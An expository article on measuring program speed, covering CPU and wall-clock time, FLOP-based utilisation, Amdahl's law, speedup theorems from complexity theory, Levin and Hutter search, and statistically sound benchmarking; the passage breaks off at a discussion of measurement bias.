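# Measuring computational speed as an objective: wall-clock time, hardware dependence and algorithmic efficiency

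## What it means for a program to be fast

Computational speed is the rate at which a computer does its work, and people usually measure it by timing a program from start to finish. Speed becomes an objective when someone tries to reduce that time, such as a programmer rewriting a slow routine or an AI system instructed to make someone else's code run faster. Both need a number that distinguishes a faster program from a slower one. Several such measures are in common use, but they can rank the same programs differently, and each depends on more than the program itself.

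### Running time as a function

Written out, the objective is to choose the program that minimises

T(program, workload, hardware, software, state of the machine)

subject to a correctness test. T is the running time. The workload is the inputs and the usage pattern on which someone times the program. Hardware covers the processor, memory and storage. Software covers everything the program runs on top of, from the operating system to the compiler that turned the source code into machine instructions. The last argument, the state of the machine, takes in whatever happens to be true at the moment of the run, such as which other programs are competing for the processor, or whether the data already sits in the cache, a small fast memory next to the processor.

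Only the first of these five arguments is the program. An engineer who moves unchanged code to a newer chip lowers T without improving the code, and so does one who picks easier inputs. To learn something about two programs by timing them, the experimenter has to hold the other four arguments fixed, which is hard to do across laboratories. Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022), in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, a survey of ways to make the training of neural networks cheaper, treat training time as a direct measure of efficiency and still call comparing it across papers "dubious at best", because each paper's times depend on its own hardware and software. (Even on one machine, two runs of the same program rarely take exactly the same time.)

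The correctness test matters as much as T does. Without it, the winning program would be one that exits at once and returns nothing. The test is simple for a sorting routine, but in many tasks correctness comes in degrees. *Guidelines for Experimental Algorithmics in Network Analysis* (Angriman, van der Grinten and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of betweenness centrality, a score for how often a point in a network lies on the shortest paths between other points. Computing the scores exactly takes time proportional to the number of points times the number of links, which is usually too long for networks with millions of both. The KADABRA algorithm, which the paper studies, samples paths at random and guarantees only that its scores fall within a chosen error with a chosen probability. Such approximations can be much faster, but whether KADABRA is a faster program for the same task or a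 program for an easier task depends on whether the test accepts approximate scores.

When quality is a matter of degree, Bartoldson and colleagues report the speedup together with the relative change in quality. If the old training recipe reaches quality Q in time T, and the new one reaches Q′ in time T′, the speedup is ε = T/T′ and the relative change in quality is δ = (Q′ − Q)/Q. For example, if a model trains to 80% accuracy in 100 hours and a new recipe reaches 78% in 50 hours, ε is 2 and δ is −0.025. A recipe with ε above 1 and δ at or above zero is better than the old one. If ε is above 1 but δ is negative, the time saved has to be weighed against the loss in quality, so the speedup alone is not enough to compare the recipes.

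### Wall-clock time and CPU time

Wall-clock time is the real time that elapses between the start and end of a run. CPU time is the time that processors (central processing units, or CPUs) spend executing the program, excluding waiting. On Unix-like systems, the `time` command reports both. The standard for that command, The Open Group's *time* (2024), requires it to print the elapsed or "real" time and then the CPU time in two parts, user and system. According to Linux man-pages' *time(7)*, user time is spent on the program's own code and system time on work inside the operating system. If the command prints 10 seconds real, 2 seconds user and half a second system, a processor worked on the program for 2.5 seconds. The program spent the other 7.5 seconds waiting, perhaps for a disk, a network or a turn on a busy processor.

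Whether to minimise processor time or elapsed time depends on the program. GNU, the free-software project behind the standard C library on most Linux systems, advises people optimising a program to look at processor time. It calls elapsed time "useless" for this purpose because a process may spend it waiting for storage or for other processes. This is good advice for a sequential program, one that does a single thing at a time and mostly computes. Angriman and colleagues also recommend processor time for such programs, because the operating system's scheduling and other processes on the machine affect it less.

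GNU's advice is too broad as a general rule, though. If a program sorts a file too big for memory, it spends most of its run reading from disk, and a better version that read less would hardly reduce CPU time. Angriman and colleagues make an exception for algorithms of this kind because they consider it unfair to ignore the time spent on storage, and they recommend wall-clock time for parallel programs as well. According to GNU's *Time Basics*, the processor time available in any interval is the elapsed time multiplied by the number of CPUs, so an eight-processor machine has 80 seconds of processor time available in 10 seconds. Suppose a sequential program takes 60 seconds by both measures, and a parallel version running on eight processors finishes in 10 seconds but uses 72 seconds of CPU time because the processors have to coordinate. The parallel version is six times faster by wall-clock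 time but 20% slower by CPU time.

CPU time is also less reliable than its decimal places suggest. The Open Group records an objection, raised when the command was first proposed for standardisation, that the underlying definitions are vague, so nobody could accurately compare the figures between systems or even between two runs. The Open Group kept the command anyway, as an aid to debugging and human judgement.

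### Latency and throughput

Many programs handle a stream of requests, and their speed is measured in two ways. Latency is the time taken to finish one request, and throughput is the number of requests finished per unit of time. If a server handles requests one at a time and each takes 10 milliseconds, its latency is 10 milliseconds and its throughput can reach 100 requests a second. Shortening the work on each request improves both latency and throughput.

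Batching can increase throughput but also increase latency. Suppose a server takes 10 milliseconds to process one request, but can process eight together in 20 milliseconds because it loads the necessary data once for all eight. Batching raises its maximum throughput fourfold, from 100 to 400 requests a second. But if requests arrive at an even 80 a second, or one every 12.5 milliseconds, the first request in each batch waits 87.5 milliseconds for the other seven and then 20 more for processing. Its latency rises from 10 milliseconds to 107.5. Even the last request in the batch takes 20 milliseconds, twice as long as it would alone.

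Which server is faster also depends on the workload. At 300 requests a second, the one-at-a-time server cannot keep up, so its queue and latency grow for as long as the traffic lasts. The batching server keeps up and finishes every request within about 43 milliseconds. It therefore has the worse latency at 80 requests a second but the better latency at 300, with the same code on the same machine. The same two measures also apply when timing an AI agent.

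### Counting operations

Counting operations instead of seconds makes the measurement depend less on the machine. For comparisons across processors, Angriman and colleagues suggest counting instructions executed or memory accesses, both mostly independent of a processor's internal design, or something specific to the algorithm, such as the number of network links it visits. In AI the usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Multiplying two n × n matrices (grids of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes about 2n³ FLOP, because each of the n² entries in the answer needs n multiplications and about n additions. For n = 4,096, that is about 137 billion FLOP on any machine.

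Bartoldson and colleagues note that the floating-point operation has no formal, universal definition, and that people typically count additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions and functions such as logarithms. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, gives it a legal definition: "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The usual count leaves out assignments, which only store a value.

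FLOP/s is the number of floating-point operations performed per second. Every chip has a peak rate, and utilisation is the share of that peak that a program achieves. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a large AI model, uses 2,250 trillion FLOP/s as the peak for one Nvidia B300, a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind that does most AI arithmetic. At that rate, the multiplication above would take about 61 microseconds. A kernel is the small program that carries out one such operation on a GPU. If a kernel takes 122 microseconds to do the multiplication, its utilisation is 50%.

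Whole training runs tend to do worse than that. Their efficiency is usually measured by model FLOPs utilisation, which *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the computing systems behind language models, defines as the model's observed FLOP/s divided by the combined peak of all the chips. For a language model, *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) multiplies the tokens (words or pieces of words) processed per second by the FLOP each token requires, then divides by the peak. The Beam team estimated the FLOP per token as six times the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, that are active for that token. Their run reached 21% in steady state but averaged 18% over the steps executed because of slow warm-up after restarts. At 21%, a model with 10 billion active parameters would process roughly 7,900 tokens a second on each GPU.

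Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later. Model FLOPs utilisation does not count this repeated work, which is why its name includes the word "model". It also differs from the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display. When the bottleneck is moving data between memory and processor, GPU utilisation may stay high while model FLOPs utilisation drops, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* points out, because the chip is busy largely with something other than arithmetic.

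This is also why a FLOP count is a poor substitute for measured running time. Bartoldson and colleagues timed matrix multiplications on an Nvidia A100 GPU and found that time rose in proportion to FLOP for matrices of about 4,096 rows or more. For small matrices the two could be unrelated, because the fixed time needed to start each kernel and the speed of memory mattered more. They then altered ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network. Replacing each of its large matrices with a product of two thinner ones cut the FLOP count significantly but made the network slower. Removing its normalisation steps, which rescale numbers between layers, barely changed the FLOP count but made the network significantly faster. These tests show that a change can reduce FLOP and still increase running time, but they did not hold accuracy constant, so they don't show which network to use.

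### Speedup and Amdahl's law

Speedup is the baseline's time divided by the new program's time. A speedup of 2x means the new program takes half the time, and anything below 1x is a slowdown. Angriman and colleagues class speedup as a system-independent measure, suitable even for comparing a CPU program with a GPU program if the same baseline has been timed on each program's machine. That seems too generous, because the ratio stays the same on a different machine only if both times change by the same factor. The ResNet-50 results give little reason to expect that when one program spends its time on arithmetic and the other on moving data.

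A different trap lies in quoting the speedup of a part as if it were the speedup of the whole. Let the baseline take one unit of time, and let a fraction f of that time go on the part that someone improves. If that part becomes s times faster, it now takes f/s. The rest still takes 1 − f. The new total is (1 − f) + f/s, and dividing the old time by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

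If a kernel accounts for a fraction f = 0.5 of a program's running time and becomes s = 10 times faster, the new running time is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original, a speedup of 1.82x. Making the kernel a hundred times faster would give 1.98x, and no value of s gives more than 2x. In general, the limit is 1/(1 − f). After the tenfold improvement, the kernel takes only 9% of the new running time, so further work on it can gain at most another 1.1x.

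The law is named after Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, though his original paper contains no equations. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) argued against the common expectation that the next advances would come from connecting computers together. He observed that for about ten years, "housekeeping" (managing data, as opposed to working on the problem) had made up some 40% of the instructions that computers executed, and that it appeared inherently sequential. A special-purpose machine might reduce that share by a factor of two but was unlikely to reduce it by a factor of three. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate, no matter how many processors shared the remaining work.

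Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, quantified the same point for chips with many processors, or cores. When 99% of the work can run in parallel, 256 cores give a speedup of 72x and 1,024 cores only 91x. They also used the law to compare ways of dividing a chip's hardware among cores. In their model, fusing r basic cores makes one core that is only √r times as fast, but including one such core can still make the whole chip faster. On a chip with room for 256 basic cores, with 97.5% of the work parallel, the best design with identical cores reaches a speedup of 51.2x, while a design with one large core and many small ones reaches 125x, because the large core shortens the sequential part of the work, when the rest of the chip would be idle.

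All these figures assume, as Hill and Marty spell out, that the parallel part of a program divides perfectly among any number of processors, with no overhead. In real programs coordination takes time, so the formula tends to overstate their speedup. The law also assumes a fixed problem size, which can make it understate the speedup possible on larger problems. In a note to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel observed that larger problems can shrink the sequential share until it is negligible, which makes large numbers of processors very efficient. The fraction f therefore depends on the workload as well as the program, and an engineer who measures it on small test inputs may be working on the wrong part of the code.

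## What theory says about the fastest program

Complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory a problem requires. Complexity theorists count steps on an idealised computer instead of seconds on a real one, and they usually describe the workload by a single number, the size of the input. Even with these simplifications, some tasks have no fastest program. For many others, there is a general method that in theory comes within a small factor of the best program's speed but would never finish in practice.

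### Counting steps and ignoring constants

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the usual conventions for measuring running time. The theorist first picks a reference machine, traditionally a Turing machine, which has finitely many internal states and moves along a tape divided into squares, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each move counts as one step. The program's running time t(n) is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of size n, so a single slow input determines t(n) even if the program is fast on all the others of that size.

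Theorists then compare only how fast these functions grow. A function g belongs to O(f), read "order f", if there are constants c and n₀ such that g(n) < c·f(n) for every n from n₀ upwards. A program with running time g counts as faster than one with running time f if g belongs to O(f) but f does not belong to O(g). By this definition, a program that takes 5n² steps is no faster than one that takes 5,000n², because c can be large enough to cover the thousandfold difference. Theorists ignore constants deliberately, to keep the comparison from depending on the chip, since a better chip also changes running time by a roughly constant factor. But this leaves out a lot of engineering too. Making a program three times faster at every input size, or halving the computation that an AI training run needs, may change only the constant.

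Suppose one program takes 100 n log₂ n steps and another takes n². The first program's step count grows more slowly, so in theory it is faster. But at n = 100 it takes about 66,000 steps, while the n² program takes 10,000. The two take the same number of steps when n = 100 log₂ n, at about n = 1,000. At n = 1,000,000, the n² program takes about 500 times as many steps as the first.

If the n² program runs on a machine ten times faster than the other program's, the two take the same time when n = 1,000 log₂ n, at about n = 13,700. With a machine a thousand times faster, the crossover moves to about 2.1 million. No fixed speedup eliminates the crossover, because n / log₂ n grows without limit. But if all the inputs have fewer than a thousand items, the n² program is the better choice on any machine that runs both programs at the same number of steps per second.

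### The linear speedup theorem

Step counts depend on the machine more than they seem to. Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, proved that for any Turing machine with several tapes, another can do the same work in half the steps. The original machine's next two moves depend only on its internal state, the symbols under its reading heads and the symbols right beside them. The new machine holds two of the old symbols in each square of its tapes and keeps track of a few more in its control unit, so it can carry out both moves at once. Repeating the construction cuts the steps to a quarter, then an eighth, and so on.

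In its usual modern form, the theorem covers any speedup factor c. If a machine with two or more tapes solves a problem in f(n) steps, another machine with the same number of tapes solves it in at most

f(n)/c + 2n + 3

steps. The 2n + 3 steps pay for reading the input and rewriting it in packed symbols. After that, six steps of the new machine reproduce m steps of the old one, where m is the number of old symbols packed into each new symbol, so any m above 6c is enough. For f(n) = n², n = 1,000 and c = 10, the bound falls from 1,000,000 steps to 102,003. A program that takes 3n steps gains much less, because most of its time already goes on reading the input.

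The speedup requires a much larger alphabet. A tenfold speedup means packing about 60 symbols into one, so if the old tape used three different symbols, the new one needs about 3⁶⁰, or 4 × 10²⁸. The control unit needs a rule for each of them, so nobody could build it. The step count doesn't reflect this growth because it treats every move as one step, however much the move accomplishes. Real processors use a modest version of this trick when they handle 64 bits at a time instead of 8, and the extra circuitry costs money and uses power. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, calls the theorem "cheating somewhat".

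Maass and Slaman note that linear speedup is not available for running time on random-access machines, idealised computers that can fetch any memory cell directly. The choice of model can also change the growth rate. Hartmanis and Stearns show that a one-tape machine can do in T² steps what a multi-tape machine does in T. The one-tape machine has to store all the tapes on its single tape and imitate each move by sweeping across the written part, which can grow with each move. A statement such as "this takes n² steps" is therefore incomplete without the machine model.

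### Functions with no fastest program

Results about Turing machines might depend on details specific to that model. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2005), Manuel Blum wanted as a graduate student to study complexity independently of any specific machine. In 1967 he published two axioms for a measure of cost, where Φᵢ(n) is the cost of running program i on input n.

1. Φᵢ(n) has a value exactly when program i halts on input n.
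2. Some procedure can decide, for any i, n and m, whether Φᵢ(n) = m.

Running time satisfies both axioms, because one can run the program for m steps and see whether it halts on the last of them. Memory use does too, provided that it is left undefined for runs that never end. *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* (Hartmanis and Hopcroft, 1971) also gives measures that fail. Assigning zero to every run breaks the first axiom, because even endless runs get a value. Assigning zero to runs that halt and leaving the rest undefined breaks the second, because deciding whether the value is zero would mean deciding whether an arbitrary program halts, which no procedure can do.

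These two axioms are enough to prove Blum's speedup theorem. Choose any computable function r, however fast it grows. Then there is a computable function f such that for every program i that computes f, some other program j also computes f, and

Φᵢ(n) ≥ r(Φⱼ(n)) for all but finitely many n.

With r(m) = 2ᵐ, for example, program j takes at most the logarithm of program i's time on large enough inputs. If i takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on such an input, j takes at most 1,000. The theorem also applies to j, so a third program takes at most the logarithm of j's time, and so on without end. The function f therefore has no fastest program, even approximately.

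Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove this by building f so that programs that use too little memory cannot compute it. They start with memory because a program can reuse it, and then extend the result to every other measure. They take a numbered list of all programs and a function h that grows so fast that h(n) > r(h(n − 1)). To define f(n), they find the lowest-numbered program i that they have not yet struck off and that handles input n in less than h(n − i) memory. They strike it off and set f(n) to its output plus one, so that it cannot be a program for f. If there is no such program, f(n) is zero. Any program i that computes f must use at least h(n − i) memory on all but finitely many inputs, or they would have struck it off.

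The threshold h(n − i) falls as i rises, so programs further down the list can use less memory. A new program can beat program i by ignoring the first i programs on the list. The construction strikes off each of them at most once, so beyond some input v they no longer affect f. The new program stores the values of f up to v in a table. Beyond v, it simulates only programs numbered i + 1 and above, for which h(n − i − 1) memory is enough. Because of how h was chosen, program i uses more than r(h(n − i − 1)) memory.

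Nobody can compute v, however, because that would mean knowing which programs the construction will eventually strike off. The survey *Ten Years of Speedup* (van Emde Boas, 1975) reports Blum's proof that for large enough r, no procedure can turn every program for f into one that is faster by r. Storing the whole table gives a program that is fast almost everywhere but has an unpredictable size. Storing only how many of the ignored programs the construction will ever strike off keeps the program small, but it then runs slowly on an initial stretch, of unknown length, of the inputs. Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that this trade-off is unavoidable for large speedups.

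Hartmanis and Hopcroft use the theorem to compare two computers, one absurdly fast and the other managing a single operation every hundred years. For some functions, every program on the fast computer loses to some program on the slow one once the inputs are large enough. (Finding the winning program is, again, impossible in general.)

### What this means for ordinary functions

Blum's theorem guarantees that some functions have no fastest program, and the known examples were constructed to have this property. Van Emde Boas thought it highly unlikely that such a construction could also encode an interesting mathematical theory, and knew of no such result. Hartmanis and Hopcroft also show that, under any measure, many functions have best programs that can't be improved by more than a fixed overhead function.

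Sorting by comparison has a known lower bound. A program that sorts n items by comparing them has to distinguish between all n! possible orders, and each comparison has two outcomes, so it needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. For 1,000 items, the minimum is 8,530. The bound grows like n log₂ n, and well-known sorting programs match that growth. Engineers can still improve the constant factor, but no comparison sort can reduce the worst-case time to the logarithm of what it is now.

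The theorem rules out a perfect optimiser, a tool that turns every program into the fastest equivalent one. It does not rule out compilers that improve most programs somewhat. It also gives no reason to expect endless gains from tuning a particular piece of software, including an AI system's own code. The theorem concerns behaviour as inputs grow without limit, and van Emde Boas observes that a program that is faster only for inputs beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is worthless in practice.

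A weaker kind of speedup does occur in natural problems. Van Emde Boas describes work by Meyer and Stockmeyer on regular expressions, which are patterns that match strings of text. The problem is to decide whether there is any string that a given pattern, written in a notation that allows squaring, does not match. For any program that solves it, there are infinitely many patterns on which that program uses exponential memory while another program uses only logarithmic memory. The second program is the first with a special case added. It recognises a family of patterns on which the first uses a lot of memory, answers those immediately and runs the first program on everything else. It uses less memory on infinitely many patterns, but it may be no better on the ones that matter in practice.

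### Levin's search

If a good program exists but nobody knows it, one option is to try every program. In 1973, Leonid Levin published a systematic way to do this for problems whose answers are quick to check, such as factorisation. Finding the factors of a 400-digit number may be infeasible, but multiplying two proposed factors to check them is easy.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes the method as a series of rounds. In a round with a budget of t steps, the search runs each program p for t·2^(−l(p)) steps, where l(p) is the program's length in bits, and checks its output. If no output passes, the search doubles t and starts again. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the steps, so shorter programs get more time.

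The running time follows from adding up the budgets. If no program is the opening segment of another, the shares 2^(−l(p)) add up to at most 1, and a round takes at most t steps. All the rounds up to a final budget of T then take less than 2T. In the last round, the successful program p received T·2^(−l(p)) steps. Let t* be the time p needs, including the time to check its answer. Setting the two equal gives Chedid's bound:

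total time < 2^(l(p)+1) · t*

(This assumes that the last round gave p exactly the time it needed. Because the budgets double, p may get almost twice as much, which adds another factor of two.)

The factor in front of t* does not depend on the size of the input, so O notation omits it, and Levin's search is asymptotically as fast as the best program for the problem. But for a program of only 100 bits, less than 13 characters of text, the factor is at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If that program finds the answer in a microsecond, the bound on the search time is more than 10¹⁶ years.

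Chedid describes Ray Solomonoff's 1985 proposal to reduce the factor by letting programs refer to solutions of earlier problems. If three 10-bit references can replace 100 bits of code, the factor falls from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2³⁰, about a billion. Hutter also cites successful uses of Levin's search on difficult machine-learning problems, so the method can be useful in practice if applied carefully.

### Hutter's algorithm

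Hutter's algorithm removes both the huge multiplicative factor and the need for a quick check, but it requires proofs. It starts with an input x and a program p* that solves the problem correctly but perhaps slowly. It divides the computer's time among three processes that run side by side.

- **Proof search** gets 10% of the time. It goes through all the proofs in a formal logical system and looks at the last line of each. If that line states that some program p gives the same output as p* on every input, and that a function tₚ is an upper limit on p's running time, it adds the pair (p, tₚ) to a list.
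- **Bound evaluation** gets another 10%. It computes tₚ(x), the time limit for the actual input, for every pair on the list. As in Levin's search, shorter pairs get larger shares. It records which program has the lowest limit so far.
- **Execution** gets 80%. It runs the program with the lowest limit for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time starting afresh with whichever program is currently the best. When a run finishes, it prints the answer and stops everything. Until the other processes have found something, it runs p*.

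The method does not need to check the answer, because every program that the execution process runs is either p* or has been proved equivalent to it. The method can therefore handle problems that Levin's search cannot, such as matrix multiplication, for which Hutter had no fast enough check.

For every program p that has such a proof, Hutter shows that the total time on input x is at most

5·tₚ(x) + dₚ·time_tₚ(x) + cₚ

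Here tₚ(x) is the proven limit on p's running time, and time_tₚ(x) is the time it takes to compute that limit. The constants dₚ and cₚ depend on p but not on x. The 5 comes from the execution process. The first run long enough for p to finish may be up to twice as long as tₚ(x), and the shorter runs before it add up to about as much again, which makes 4·tₚ(x). Since execution gets only 80% of the computer's time, the total is 4/0.8 = 5 times tₚ(x). Giving execution a larger share brings the factor down towards 4, and Hutter reports that he could not get it lower. (*The New AI* puts the factor at 1 + ε, with ε as small as one likes, but the 2002 proof does not go that far.)

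Matrix multiplication illustrates the bound. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ operations, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes about n^2.81 times a larger constant. At n = 4,096, n³ is only about five times n^2.81, so a constant five times as large would cancel the gain. Hutter's algorithm will eventually find Strassen's method through its proof search, without being given it. If a method taking a multiple of n² log n operations exists and has a suitable proof, the search will eventually find that too. For large enough matrices, the algorithm will then take at most about five times that method's proven time limit.

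"Large enough" is where the practical value disappears. Hutter's estimates of the constants are

dₚ = 40·2^(l(p)+l(tₚ))
cₚ = 40·2^(l(proof)+1) · O(l(proof)²)

where l is again a length in bits. The second constant is so large because the proof search may have to go through every shorter proof before it reaches the right one. Suppose the proof is 1,000 bits long, or 125 characters, which is very short for a formal proof about a useful program. Even without the squared term, cₚ is more than 10³⁰² steps. A computer that had performed 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶. Hutter points out that the proof search can remember its progress, so a user who solves the same problem repeatedly pays cₚ only once, but nobody could pay it even once. He hopes for better theorem provers and, more speculatively, for kinds of proof that are exponentially quicker to check.

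The other constant, dₚ, matters when no limit on a program's running time is quick to compute. The running time itself can then serve as the limit, but computing it means running the program. The overall factor becomes 5 + dₚ, which is exponential in the program's length, as in Levin's search.

Hutter's algorithm is consistent with Blum's theorem because it comes within a factor of five only of the best program that has proofs for any given function. A computer can list the programs that have proofs and run them in parallel. Blum used a similar method to show that, when the speedup is large enough, no computer can list programs for the function so that every program for it has a much faster one on the list. Running the whole list in parallel would give a program about as fast as any on it, so no listed program could be much faster than that one. A function with Blum's speedup must therefore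 have programs that are much faster than Hutter's algorithm but lack the proofs that would put them on its list.

Hutter's algorithm is also missing from its own list. It gives the same answers as p*, but van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that the logical system inside it cannot prove this. Such a proof would establish the system's consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that the system cannot prove its own consistency.

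Hutter's algorithm adds only a fixed number of instructions to whatever p* it starts from, whereas Blum's ever-faster programs keep getting longer. If p* is the shortest program provably equivalent to the original, the result is nearly the shortest program for the task and, up to the factor of five and the additive terms, as fast as any program with a proof. Hutter ends by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs will typically produce programs that are slow on inputs of practical size. Levin's search, matrix multiplication and his own algorithm all suggest that it will, though he says this may only reflect "our inability to do better".

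## Timing a program: noise and bias

Theory ignores constant factors, so a programmer who wants to know whether a change made a program 3% faster has to time both versions. Every timing contains two kinds of error:

measured time = true time + bias + noise

Noise is random variation from one run to the next, for instance because another program briefly took over the processor. If the runs are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n runs has a standard error of σ/√n, so quadrupling the number of runs halves the standard error. Measurement bias is an error that comes from the experimental setup and is the same in every run, so averaging more runs does not reduce it.

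### Warm-up, clock resolution and repetition

The first runs of a program are often slower than later ones, because its data is not yet in the cache. Java programs take longer to warm up, because the virtual machine compiles the most frequently run code into machine instructions while the program runs. *Statistically Rigorous Java Performance Evaluation* (Georges, Buytaert and Eeckhout, 2007) recommends measuring start-up and steady state separately. For start-up, the experimenter launches a fresh virtual machine for each timing and runs the program once. For steady state, the experimenter launches several virtual machines, runs the program many times in each, and keeps only the timings from after the start-up phase. Start-up matters more for a command that finishes in a second, and steady state for a server that runs for weeks.

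The timer itself has limits. Its precision is the smallest interval it can register, and its accuracy is the largest error it can make. Chen and Revels (2016), in *Robust benchmarking in noisy environments*, give an example with a precision of about 1 nanosecond and an accuracy of about 1,000. If a function takes 200 nanoseconds, that error can be five times as long as the function itself. The remedy is to time many calls together and divide by their number. With 1,000 calls, the error per call is at most 1 nanosecond, which is the smallest interval the timer can register, so Chen and Revels see no reason to use more. The experimenter also has to check that the compiler has not deleted the code under test because nothing uses its result. (All of this assumes that the program leaves the timer alone.)

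Chance also enters at several levels. Timings vary within a run. Whole runs differ because the operating system puts the program in different parts of memory, and compiling the same source code twice can produce two programs of different speeds. Kalibera and Jones (2020), in *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals*, recommend repeating the experiment from a level high enough to include all of these. Because restarting and recompiling take time, they also work out how many measurements to take before the next restart:

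n = √(c · V_within / V_between), rounded up

Here c is the number of measurements that would take as long as one restart. V_within is the variance between measurements in the same run, and V_between is the variance from the level above. In their worked example, each compiled program runs once, the first 10 measurements are warm-up, V_within is 12.7 and V_between is 0.4, so n is 18. If V_between were 16, n would be only 3, and the experimenter would do better to use the time compiling and running more copies.

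### Minimum, median or mean

Chen and Revels recommend using the minimum of repeated timings. In their model, each run takes the program's undisturbed time plus delays from outside the program, such as interruptions by the operating system. Delays are never negative, so the shortest run is the one with the least disturbance. When they timed a small program in repeated trials of 10,000 measurements each, the timings clustered around two values. The mean and the median shifted between these values from trial to trial, but the minimum did not.

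Georges and colleagues show how a program's minimum running time can mislead. They compared five garbage collectors, the parts of a Java virtual machine that free unused memory. SemiSpace clearly beat GenCopy on the best of 30 runs, but their mean times were very close, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. SemiSpace had at least one very good run and many mediocre ones, so its users would mostly get mediocre performance.

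Whether to use the minimum, mean or median depends on what the experimenter wants to know. The minimum is good for checking whether the code itself has become slower. The developers of the Julia programming language use it this way on more than 1,300 benchmarks, and Chen and Revels count a rise of 30% or more in the minimum as a serious regression. Using the minimum requires that nothing outside the program speeds up a run, so Chen and Revels assume that the processor's power settings are already at maximum performance. The mean is better for predicting total running time, because a thousand runs, including any slow ones, take about a thousand times the mean. The median describes a typical run and is mostly unaffected by rare slow ones.

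### A 3% gain that the timings do not support

Suppose a programmer times six separate runs of an old program and six of a new one. The figures below are invented.

| Version | Times (ms) | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100, 104, 97, 106, 95, 98 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| New | 92, 101, 100, 94, 98, 97 | 97 | 97.5 | 92 |

The new program takes 3% less time by the mean and about the same by the minimum, though only 1.5% less by the median. To see whether the timings support a gain of 3%, the programmer needs a confidence interval for the ratio of the two means. Kalibera and Jones take one from a 1954 result by Fieller. Let O and N be the mean times of the old and new programs, and let e_O² and e_N² be their squared standard errors, meaning the variance of the runs divided by the number of runs. Let t be the value from Student's t-distribution for the chosen confidence level.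 Then define

a = O² − t²·e_O²
b = N² − t²·e_N²

and the limits of the interval for N/O are

(O·N ± √((O·N)² − a·b)) / a

In the example, the variances are 18 and 12 over six runs of each program, so e_O² is 3 and e_N² is 2. For 95% confidence, t is 2.571, which makes a about 9,980 and b about 9,396. The interval is 0.915 to 1.028, so the new program might take anywhere from 8.5% less time than the old one to 2.8% more. With the same means and variances, the interval would include 1 with fewer than 16 runs of each program.

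Someone who doubts that the averages follow a normal distribution can use the bootstrap instead. A computer draws new sets of runs at random from the measured runs, allowing repeats, and calculates the ratio for each set. After 1,000 rounds, it sorts the ratios and takes the 25th and 975th as the limits of the 95% confidence interval. If each run contains many measurements, the computer first draws runs and then draws measurements within them.

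A common shortcut is to compute a confidence interval for each mean and check whether the two overlap. Kalibera and Jones point out that with 95% intervals, this test gives a false positive less than 1% of the time, so it misses real differences more often than people expect. They also criticise testing only for the existence of a difference, because with enough runs even a trivial one becomes statistically significant. A confidence interval for the ratio of the new mean time to the old avoids this problem by showing how large the difference is likely to be. If only gains above 3% are worth having, the programmer can require the whole interval to lie below 0.97.

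Few researchers reported such intervals. Kalibera and Jones surveyed 122 papers on programming languages and computer systems from the first seven months of 2011. Of these, 90 reported running times, and 71 of those did not mention uncertainty. Sixty-five papers reported a ratio of two running times, but only three gave an uncertainty for the ratio. One of the three was Kalibera and Jones's own, and the other two seem to have left out the uncertainty in the old system's time. The survey is old and covers only five journals and conferences, so it may not describe current practice.

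### Runs that are not independent

The formula σ/√n assumes that runs are independent of one another. Chen and Revels found that this assumption often fails. In four small Julia programs, the averages of 10,000 timings did not follow the normal distribution that textbook statistics would predict. Some jumped between two values, and others drifted upwards over time, so discarding the first few runs would not have helped.

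The effect on the standard error can be large. If every pair of runs in a session has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the variance of the mean approaches ρσ² instead of zero. With a standard deviation of 4%, 100 independent runs give a standard error of 0.4%. If ρ is 0.25, the standard error is about 2%, and more runs in the same session cannot reduce it below 2%. Starting new sessions does reduce it, which is why Kalibera and Jones repeat the higher levels of the experiment as well as the lowest.

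Chen and Revels derive a similar limit from their model of delays. Let a program have k instructions and an undisturbed running time of t₀. In the worst case, every source of delay strikes at every instruction, and the average over many runs approaches

t₀ + k·(sum of the delays)

Averaging over more runs shrinks the timer's error toward zero, but it doesn't remove delays caused by the machine. If something on the machine adds 5 microseconds to every run of a 100-microsecond program, the average approaches 105 microseconds.

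### How the setup changes the result

A constant delay would do little harm if it affected both programs equally, but a comparison goes wrong when the setup favours one of them. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) showed how easily this happens in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*. They measured the speedup from changing a compiler's setting from -O2 to -O3, which applies more optimisations. They tested the 12 C programs in SPEC CPU2006, a standard benchmark suite, and varied two things unrelated to the optimisations.

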